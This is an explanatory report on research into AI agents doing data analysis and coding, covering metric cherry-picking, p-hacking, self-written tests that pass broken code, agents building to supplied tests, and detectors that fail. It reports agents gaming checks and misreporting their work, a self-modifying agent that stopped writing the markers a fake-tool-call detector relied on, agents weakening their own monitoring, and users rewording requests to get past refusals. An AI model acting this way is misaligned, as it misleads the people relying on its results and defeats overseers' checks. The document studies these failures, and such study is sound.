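To test how systems choose metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours, and the task gives no reason to prefer either. The researchers then corrupted some of the test labels so that the two metrics disagreed. When they flipped 30% of the labels on the sequences with the most shapes, a simple baseline model scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric. A system could therefore make its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

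Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, including the ten in which it was lower than the colour metric. When the instructions listed the colour metric first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and used substitutes, such as the training loss or a measure it had devised itself.

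Luo and colleagues found that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily, but found no evidence of deliberate misuse. With ten runs in each condition, they could have missed a mild preference for the higher number but would have detected a strong one. All three runs in which Agent Laboratory dropped the colour metric came from the condition where the shape metric was higher. Arbitrary choices are still a problem for whoever set the task, because they asked for two metrics and received neither in 40% of one system's runs.

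In a related experiment, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70% on the test set. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. The system had shrunk the supplied dataset or generated a new one, without using the test labels, and the papers sometimes failed to mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, to speed up training or prototyping according to its logs. A reader who saw only the paper could not tell whether the score came from a shortcut or from fraud.

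### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They asked each system to pick a winner. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate now had the worst test result, and asked again. They repeated this ten times for each project.

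| Share of picks | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best candidate on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best candidate on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst candidate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. A system that uses test scores to pick the winner can't then present the winner's test score as a fair estimate, which is why AutoML keeps its test set out of the search. One could still defend the systems' picks, because a candidate that does well in validation but badly on the test set looks suspicious.

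No user asked either system to favour high test scores. The developers gave the selection step access to the scores, and could presumably remove most of the problem by hiding them. The experiments also cover only two systems, both from 2025, and one of them wrote its code with o3-mini, an old model by now.

### A compelling finding in data with no effect

Newer agents check their work much more, but some still lead with false findings. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) reported simulations of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. A random half of the participants at each site received the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them, because the equations that generated the outcomes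 did not include treatment.

The researchers gave 100 such datasets to four agents and asked them for a finding to lead with. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of the datasets. The agents could choose from 18 outcome measurements, so the chance of at least one false positive in a dataset would be about 60% if the measurements were independent. Comparing subgroups and changing the control variables could raise that chance further.

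| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of these, opening stated that the finding fails or fits chance | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Significant lead without such a statement, as a share of all usable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 1% | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 18% | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 65% | 31% | 26% |
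| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 54% | 35% | 25% |

The first column gives the study's headline range of 54% to 98%. The last column, calculated from the others, is arguably fairer to the agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a significant result in most of its reports, but in about two thirds of those it told the reader near the top that the result did not hold up. A program that collected only the p-values would miss this warning, because the agents never returned the corrected p-value for their lead finding.

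Most of the agents corrected for the number of tests they had run. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for all of their significant leads, Claude Opus 5.5 for 96% and GPT-6-Luna for 58%. But they seldom put the corrected value in the opening of the report, doing so for between 7% and 25% of significant leads, depending on the agent.

The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from faults in the analyses themselves. In a companion simulation, the researchers took analyses that GPT-6-Luna had selected and ran them on fresh data with no effect. The results were significant in 4.1% to 5.9% of datasets, as expected from a sound test.

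Agents might behave oddly when given artificial data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from three published studies, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They reassigned the treatment at random in the first two and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so any effect an agent found would again be false. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97.1% of these 102 datasets.

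### How far did the request invite this?

The prompt pushed the agent quite far toward looking for a strong result. It said that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. It encouraged the agent to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants, and to decide which finding to lead with. An assistant who received this request from a manager would probably also look for the strongest result. The prompt didn't rule out "there is no finding" as an answer, but nothing in it suggested that this answer would be welcome.

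Other parts of the prompt countered this pressure by asking the agent to explain its choice, discuss the exploratory nature of the finding and describe the alternatives. Choosing a lead for a future study is also a legitimate use of exploratory analysis, as long as nobody treats the p-value as if the analysis had been fixed beforehand. Gunsilius and colleagues call the pressure relatively mild. All their simulations with agents used this request for a compelling finding or a close variant, so the rates measure how often agents deliver a false finding under that request, not how often they would after a neutral question. Adding a neutral arm on the same datasets would be easy and useful.

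The differences between agents are easier to interpret, because all four had the same request and the same data. The differences grew when the researchers used a blunter request. They gave agents the survey from a well-known economics paper about fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, and asked them to lead with the most statistically compelling of the analyses they could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose on that basis in 97.1% of its runs, GPT-6-Luna in 3 of 3,000, and GPT-6.1-Sol in none.

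The agents' choices matched what they had said. The researchers reran each agent on random subsets of the restaurants and recorded whether it picked its original analysis again. GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 18.1% of subsets where that analysis was at least as significant as it had been originally, and in 8.9% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figures were 90.2% and 90.4%, so its choice did not depend on the result. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but behaved much the same when the researchers disguised the data. Yet the same model had led with a false positive in 74 of the 100 simulated datasets, so it is hard to say that any of these agents simply does or does not p-hack.

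Checking each analysis for mistakes would not have caught the selection, because another model judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the restaurant data to be methodologically sound. The agent had several defensible ways to measure employment, such as headcount or full-time equivalents, and it chose each one at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. Significance did not fully determine the choice, though. The agent favoured full-time equivalents without managers, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

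### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents repeat a study in which 73 teams of human researchers had used the same survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) each did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts.

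The default prompt was neutral. A second told the agent it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and therefore supported tougher immigration laws. The third, "confirmatory" prompt asked it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Default | Stated belief | Confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
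| Codex: runs that declared support | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but had no detectable effect on their average estimates, and the small rise in verdicts supporting the hypothesis could be chance. The confirmatory prompt greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, but the share of its estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Comparing only the estimates would have missed most of the prompt's effect.

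Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change to missing decision rules. A rule might be that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six coefficients are negative and significant. Under the default prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule, compared with 8 under the confirmatory prompt. The share of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell further, from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. The researchers found only three runs that actively loosened a criterion, one of which treated a p-value of 0.10 as support.

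Omission can't be the whole explanation, though. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule declared support, but so did at least 6 of the 8 with one. Under the default prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. In the confirmatory runs, a written rule evidently did not stop Claude Code from giving the answer the prompt asked for, perhaps because the rule was easier to satisfy or because Claude Code ignored it in its conclusion.

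This behavior followed an explicit instruction, which a human assistant might also have obeyed. Human researchers' conclusions can also differ from their results without any such instruction. Among the original 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. The agents do have more estimates to choose from. Claude Code produced 52.9 per run under the default prompt, compared with 17.9 for Codex and 15.9 for a sample of 20 human teams.

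### Correct numbers from selected days

Companies have started to give agents this kind of work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. Employees ask the agent for results, have it investigate anomalies, or schedule it to report every morning. People still decide whether to launch the product.

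The system's designers accepted that a language model will not behave the same way every time, so they limited what it can affect. The model decides which procedures to run and in what order, while ordinary code computes every number. When someone asks for a daily report on an experiment, the model first looks up which dates have data, then requests the results for those dates through tools that reject invalid requests and skip dates the platform has excluded. It must also retrieve a set of health checks on the experiment. A template then blocks the report unless every section has content and every table and figure links back to the output of an analysis tool.

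This design should prevent invented numbers in the tables, but it does not prevent p-hacking. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Some experimenters also asked it whether their version was significantly better in any seven-day period, or whether it could find valid reasons to drop a date that prevented significance. Occasionally they succeeded. A four-week experiment contains 22 seven-day periods.

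Leaving out a few bad days can make a new version look better than the old one even if its average advantage is zero. In an invented example, the new version's daily lead over ten days, in some unit, is +3, −2, +1, −4, +2, 0, +1, −3, +2 and 0, which averages zero. Without the three negative days, the average of the remaining seven is +1.29, and a standard t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.02. Code can compute both figures correctly, but the mistake is in the choice of days, which the model makes.

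Seventeen of the agent's 97 "skills" (sets of instructions that it loads when they seem relevant) deal with statistical validity, more than any other category. Daley and colleagues note that a model never follows an instruction it fails to load, and that nothing signals the omission. They attribute the p-hacking mainly to the known tendency of language models to please their users. Their account shows that it happens in real use, but they don't report how often. They also point out that analysts' time used to limit this kind of search, whereas the agent answers each new request in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for p-hacking.

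Agents refuse some requests to p-hack. According to Daley and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) showed that users can get past those refusals by reframing the request, much as the experimenter did by asking for valid reasons to remove a date. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on whether the request sounds like misconduct. The reworded request is harder to refuse because it resembles a legitimate question. Sometimes a date should be removed, for instance when a logging failure corrupted the data, and an agent that refused to consider this would be less useful and less accurate.

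### Carelessness, compliance or the score?

Agents can report false findings even when no user demands a positive result and they haven't searched for one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 425 tasks in which an agent receives a scientific question and a dataset and must choose a statistical method. One task asks whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. A few extreme data points make the relationship look highly significant in a linear regression, but a rank-based test shows no significant relationship. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme points but still used linear regression and reported a discovery.

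Nobody had asked the agent for a discovery, and it apparently just used the standard method. Training can reduce errors of this kind. Miao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on simulated problems with known answers, and its success rate on the 425 tasks was 21% higher, in relative terms, than that of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Careless choices also don't consistently favour the agent. Agent Laboratory, for example, reported the lower of two metrics because it came first.

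It is harder to tell whether an agent is complying with a request or pursuing a score. In another of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6-Luna prepared a brief on immigration and the welfare state for a team that favoured more open immigration and asked it to "lead with the most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on six questions about welfare, found a negative relationship with immigration in all of them, and led with support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". The team would have liked to hear the opposite. When the request came instead from a team that wanted less immigration, 11 of 20 runs chose the same analysis, compared with 13 of 20 for the original request.

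The agent ignored its client's politics but responded to the strength of the result. On random subsets of the countries, it picked the same analysis in 15.8% of runs when that analysis looked at least as significant as in the original brief, and in 6.4% when it did not. It seems to have taken "compelling" in the user's request to mean statistically clear, and to have selected analyses on that basis. The agent's notes were an unreliable record of what it was doing, since in them it described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

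Older models were more likely to report results that matched a political view they had been assigned. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had assigned agents a view on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned view, so findings about one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

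Luo and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence that agents select results by score, because it reversed the test scores and changed nothing in the request. Even there, the selection step did roughly what its developers had built it to do. None of these experiments traces an agent's choices back to its training, so they don't show whether rewarding models for impressive results has made them more likely to select such results without being asked.

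## Do an agent's own tests show that its work is done?

A coding agent often has to decide for itself when a job is finished. It typically writes the program and some tests, then hands over the work once the tests pass. A *test* is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. An agent that writes its own tests picks both the inputs and the expected results, so it derives its measure of success from somebody's description of the task. Programmers also test their own code and can misread a request just as easily.

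### One misunderstanding in two places

Suppose a shop asks an agent for software that accepts returns "within 30 days". The shop means 30 days after delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. It writes a rule that refuses returns on orders more than 30 days old, then a test that checks whether the rule refuses a return on an order from 31 days ago. The test passes, but a customer whose parcel took four weeks to arrive has only two days to send it back.

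*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which code and tests based on the same interpretation are wrong about the same inputs. A second agent could write the tests, but this helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, notes or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may share the error, like LEARN-Opt's three analysers.

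Writing code before tests can make an agent's own tests less reliable, because a language model generates text conditioned on everything already in its context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, warn that faulty code can therefore lead to tests with matching faults. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that refines code and tests together, reports that most of the system's failures were programs that passed its own tests but failed held-out tests. Less than 10% of the failures involved changing correct code to fit a wrong test, or dropping a valid test to keep faulty code.

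An agent that writes its tests before the code avoids copying the code's faults into them, but it may still misread the request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by people, and the suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs. Up to a quarter of a model's suites did not run, which may account for some of the shortfall. The rejection rates come from only 7 to 20 software projects per model. Claude Fable 5's suites were the most likely to accept the correct program and the least likely to reject a wrong one.

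### How much does a passing test predict?

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages, each adding to the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour after each stage, and the agents never learned the results.

In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed. The code then passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's own tests were almost useless for predicting the hidden result. For the strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, the hidden-test pass rate was 68.6% when its own tests had passed and 68.1% when they had failed. Agents tend to keep editing until their tests pass, so a pass partly reflects when they stopped.

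Agents' own passing tests were least reliable after an earlier stage went wrong. Agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. When they still finished with their own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time.

Failing tests had little effect either. The last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing fault. It had checked this explanation in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage. Many of the dismissals were probably harmless, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests, but the agents mostly made them without evidence.

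Agents' code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where their own tests exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, compared with 42.1% where they tested only some criteria. Even a test that exercises the right behaviour can expect the wrong result. The hidden tests might also have required behaviour that nobody had mentioned, so the first author examined 60 stages in which an agent had tested every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The specification stated or implied the expected behaviour in 46 of these stages, and the original code did in the other 14.

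Writing tests may still help an agent while it works. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this benefit in 500 real problems from Python projects. The six models they tested, all from late 2025, could choose whether to write new test files.

| Model | Wrote new tests, when it solved the problem | Wrote new tests, when it did not | Problems solved |
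|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.6% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.5% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 92.3% | 82.5% | 60.0% |

Most models wrote tests about as often when they failed as when they succeeded, and GPT-5.2 did nearly as well as the best models while hardly writing any. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 solved the same number of problems as before and Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer. When they told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer.

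None of these changes is statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues caution that this does not prove the two ways of working are equally good. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could also still run each project's existing tests, so the experiment measures the value of adding new ones.

Many of the new test files contained little testing. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five assertions, which fail automatically when a condition does not hold. Printing values is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar code, but an agent that looks at a printed value and decides it is fine leaves no criterion for others to check.

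### Programs that passed and did not work

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. As precautions, the workflow had an agent turn each manual into a checklist and a set of tests before any code was written, and had an agent with a fresh context audit the finished program.

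The rebuilt version of make, a program that assembles software from its source files, passed all of its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but it could still build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, and the repairs took about another week. The rebuilt version of less, which displays text files, accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. Four audits missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests had checked only that the program accepted an option, which is much easier to test than whether the option works.

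The researchers also tested the finished programs with random input, a method called fuzz testing, and found them typically as reliable as the human-written versions and often more so. But fuzz testing detects crashes and hangs, and an option that does nothing is unlikely to cause either. Tests written by people had gaps too. The rebuilt version of grep, a text-search program, lacked an option, and the grep project's published tests, the agents' tests and four audits all failed to detect this.

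Tests can also pass because they avoid the difficult part. A *mock* is an object that stands in for something the program depends on, such as a payment service. If the mock always reports a successful refund, the test passes even when the real service would reject the request. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, so a higher rate is not necessarily a fault. The study did not measure whether the agents' mocks hid errors.

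Other tests never reach the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 sets of changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Only 49.6% of the proposals that changed program code also changed tests. For accepted proposals that included test changes, the researchers measured how many of the agent's new lines ran during testing. The agent's tests raised that number in 35.9% of the Java proposals and 22.5% of the Python ones. Many of the remaining Java proposals could not improve because existing tests already ran every new line. In Python, three quarters of the proposals without a gain added tests that did not run the agent's own changes.

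### Are people's tests any better?

By one standard measure of test quality, agents' tests are now better than people's. *Mutation testing* plants small faults in a working program, for example by turning a plus into a minus or changing a number, and runs the tests on each altered version. The mutation score is

altered versions that the tests catch / all altered versions that compile

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects, had three agents write new ones, and then planted up to 120 faults in each project.

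| Who wrote the tests | All projects | Small (up to 1,000 lines) | Large (5,000 to 10,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.647 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.724 | 0.837 | 0.546 |
| People | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.566 |

The agents' advantage shrinks as projects grow, and on large projects Codex's tests scored slightly below the human ones. Some of the advantage comes from quantity, since Claude Code typically wrote about seven times as many tests as the projects' developers. Even so, an agent's tests are worth considering for a team that wants to protect working code from accidental damage.

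A mutation score cannot show whether a program does what people wanted, because mutation testing assumes the current program is correct. The shop's faulty rule accepts a return if "days since order" is at most 30. Suppose the agent writes two tests, one checking that the rule accepts a return 30 days after the order and the other checking that it refuses a return after 31 days. Changing "at most 30" to "less than 30" makes the first test fail, and changing 30 to 31 makes the second fail. The tests catch both changes and so score 100%, but the rule still counts from the wrong date.

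In one project in the experiment, Codex noticed that the code calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, when the correct answer is 4π. This was partly because the instructions told the agent not to change the code and to finish with every test passing. Pasternak and colleagues found tests whose expected results preserved an error, or no longer checked what they should, in 11.1% of 675 Codex runs.

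These agents were testing code that people had written and that had already passed people's tests. An agent testing its own new program doesn't have that assurance, so it is more likely to write tests that pass when a mistake is present and fail once it is fixed.

### When somebody else supplies the tests

Tests that the agent did not write remove the shared misunderstanding, but the agent can still pass them without delivering what people asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive table from one web framework in another. The agents had to deliver it as a reusable library, meaning code that other developers can build into their own applications. The original table passed all 222 of the researchers' tests of its behaviour.

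The 18 runs fell into three groups. Agents in the first group had no access to these tests. Agents in the second could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Agents in the third group had the same access, but their instructions left out that warning and gave less guidance about how to work.

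| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with part of the library dead or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

The tests needed a page to display the table, so agents with access usually built a demonstration page. In seven runs, the agent wrote some or all of the behaviour directly into that page, leaving the library's own version unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one run where the library's version was unused, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a run where the page did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

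The agents' final messages did not reveal the problem. One agent reported that 222 tests had passed and listed sorting, selection and resizing among the parts it had delivered, but its work was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library.

The agents without access to the 222 tests written by people built real libraries, but between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours were missing or wrong. They had checked their work by testing isolated pieces of code, which did not cover what happens when a person clicks and drags. One considered testing in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". Agents with access to the 222 tests fixed these faults, but they did worse at building a reusable library, which the tests did not measure. Training on rubrics likewise worsened qualities that the rubrics barely covered.

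Four of the six Claude runs with access still passed all 222 tests with a library that the page really used. The experiment covers one task and three runs per agent at each level of access, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. A test that uses the library from a separate application could have prevented much of the failure.

Some agents can consult a built-in check before they commit to an answer. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs prediction models and gives reasons for its choices. The researchers built the agent's verifier, which tests each reason by contradicting it. If the agent claims a feature is important, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops.

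In the agent's usual configuration, the verifier's contribution to the objective was less than 9% as large as the ordinary variation in accuracy. Gaming the verifier would have gained the agent almost nothing, so the absence of gaming there was no evidence that the verifier was robust. Lee and colleagues then gave the verifier far more weight and checked whether the agent would find an easy trick, stating only a few safe reasons. The agent did not find it, although on four of the six datasets it gave fewer reasons when told to. It had little chance to find the trick, because its feedback omitted the number of reasons and the searches were short.

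Letting the agent query the check before submitting had a clearer effect. On a credit-risk dataset, the share of its tested reasons that passed rose from 40% to 50%. But on held-out data, contradicting its reasons lowered performance by an average of 0.016, down from 0.034, so the reasons that passed mattered less to the model's predictions. The agent seems to have kept the reasons that passed the check without its explanations becoming more accurate. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one language model and six datasets, and the way the verifier scores small models may explain part of the decline.

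Lee and colleagues hypothesize that their method extends to software tests. Coding agents have more freedom than the agent in their experiment, which could query the check only four times per attempt and could not change it. An agent that writes its own tests can usually run them as often as it likes and rewrite any that fail, so overseers have good reason to keep some checks that the agent cannot run or change.

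## What goes wrong when a system sets its own detectors and triggers?

Unlike a failing test, a detector or trigger can fail without leaving a trace. If a detector misses a harmful message, nobody reviews that message, and if an agent's condition for calling a person is too narrow, the person never learns there was a decision to make. These failures are hard to notice even when people wrote the rule, and harder when the system wrote it, because people may not know what the rule is.

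### A threshold that hides harm

Many detectors score each case and flag those above a threshold. In this invented example, a platform handles 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its AI system can choose between two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 585 | 90 |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 50 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 60 |
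| Precision (share of flagged messages that are harmful) | 15% | 44% |
| Recall (share of harmful messages that are flagged) | 90% | 40% |

A system that tunes for precision will choose B and miss 60 harmful messages instead of 10. B is also more accurate, at 98.9% compared with about 95%.

Precision is a tempting metric because the platform can compute it from its reviewers' verdicts on flagged messages. Recall also depends on the missed messages, which nobody has read. After a switch from A to B, reviewers will confirm 40 harmful messages instead of 90, so the platform's records will show harm falling by more than half even though users still send 100 harmful messages. Reading a random 500 of the 9,910 messages that B leaves unflagged would turn up about three harmful ones, enough to suggest that B is missing dozens.

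B is sometimes the right choice. As with the hospital's infection models, the choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A is better only if a miss is more than 8.9 times as bad, which may not be true for spam but surely is for threats of violence.

Reviewers who can read only 90 messages will find the same 40 harmful ones under A as under B if they start with the highest scores, because both thresholds apply to the same scores and A flags everything that B flags. Limited reviewer time favors B if reviewers pick from A's pile at random, since 90 random messages would contain about 14 harmful ones. A also leaves a visible backlog of 495 messages, 50 of which are harmful. B doesn't flag those messages, so the platform loses the evidence that it needs more reviewers.

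### Breaking a detector without touching it

A system can also change what its detector receives. The clearest example is in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result. In the main experiment, this raised the share of programming problems solved from 20% to 50%.

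A smaller experiment was meant to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect faked tool calls, the agent's code inserted markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the detector counted a faked call. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding faked calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over three programming tasks.

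After 150 rounds, one descendant had reached a score of 1.67 by honest means. Its line of agents had improved the logging and then tried various ways to handle faked calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another descendant reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still fake its calls, but the detector could not catch them without the markers.

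Hiding the checking functions from the agents did not protect the detector, because it relied on markers in code that the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues report that such behaviour was more frequent when the checking functions were visible, though they give no figures. The experiment was a single run with a model that is now old, so it does not show how often this happens.

It also doesn't show that the agent meant to fool anything. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which could describe ordinary tidying. The intention makes little difference, since a search that ranks agents by score will rank an agent with the broken detector higher either way. Testing the detector on a log known to contain a faked call, written in the agent's new format, would have exposed the problem, because a working detector would have found the call. Zhang and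 colleagues also suggest giving a self-modifying system one part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest.

Agents doing routine work can also weaken detectors. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### Instructions that never load

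Many agents, including Meta's agent for A/B tests, now keep some of their instructions in files called skills. To save space, an agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. People usually write the description, but the agent decides when it applies, so the agent partly chooses its own trigger.

Nothing signals that an agent has failed to load a skill, as Daley and colleagues observed, and the results may not show it either. Suppose a company's refund skill requires a manager's approval above $500. A support agent that never opens the skill will pay a $900 refund without approval, and the customer will leave happy. The refund will count as a success on every metric the agent is likely to have chosen. Unlike the agents in *AM-Bench*, which broke limits nobody had given them, this agent had access to the company's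 written limit.

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how often agents miss skills they need. They ran three open-weight models on 82 tasks that each come with relevant skills, and added irrelevant skills to the mix.

| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant skills loaded during the task | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Runs that loaded no skill at all | 9.3% | 51.6% |
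| Relevant skills picked when the model only had to choose skills | 98.4% | 73.9% |
| Tasks solved within three attempts | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The models could still recognise most of the relevant skills when choosing was their only task, but they mostly failed to load them while also planning and doing the work. Success fell much less than loading did, because capable agents can often manage without the skill. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of the relevant skills when irrelevant ones were absent and 30.9% when they were present, yet its success rate only fell from 64.9% to 62.2%. A team that tracked only success would have barely noticed the problem. Failing to load a skill is fairly harmless if the skill just offers a handy method, but not if it contains the refund limit.

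The length of the list explains little of this. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the text about irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of relevant skills loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Telling the agent to plan its use of skills before starting raised the share only to 44.6%. In one such run, the agent wrote that it would first load three skills, but it opened only one of them and failed the task.

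Agents also missed many skills in other tests, though the rate depends heavily on the system. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) had agents look for faults in programs that run on blockchains. Depending on the set-up, the agents loaded skills in anywhere from none to all of the 40 audits, and no set-up used more than 27 of the 83 available skills. In a test reported in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by the software company Vercel, the agent did not open the relevant skill in 56% of cases.

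The more skills a job needs, the more likely an agent is to miss at least one. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent with an independent 60% chance of loading each of four skills has a 13% chance of loading all four (0.6⁴). Real misses are probably not independent, and the study's 20,400 planned trials should help show what affects them.

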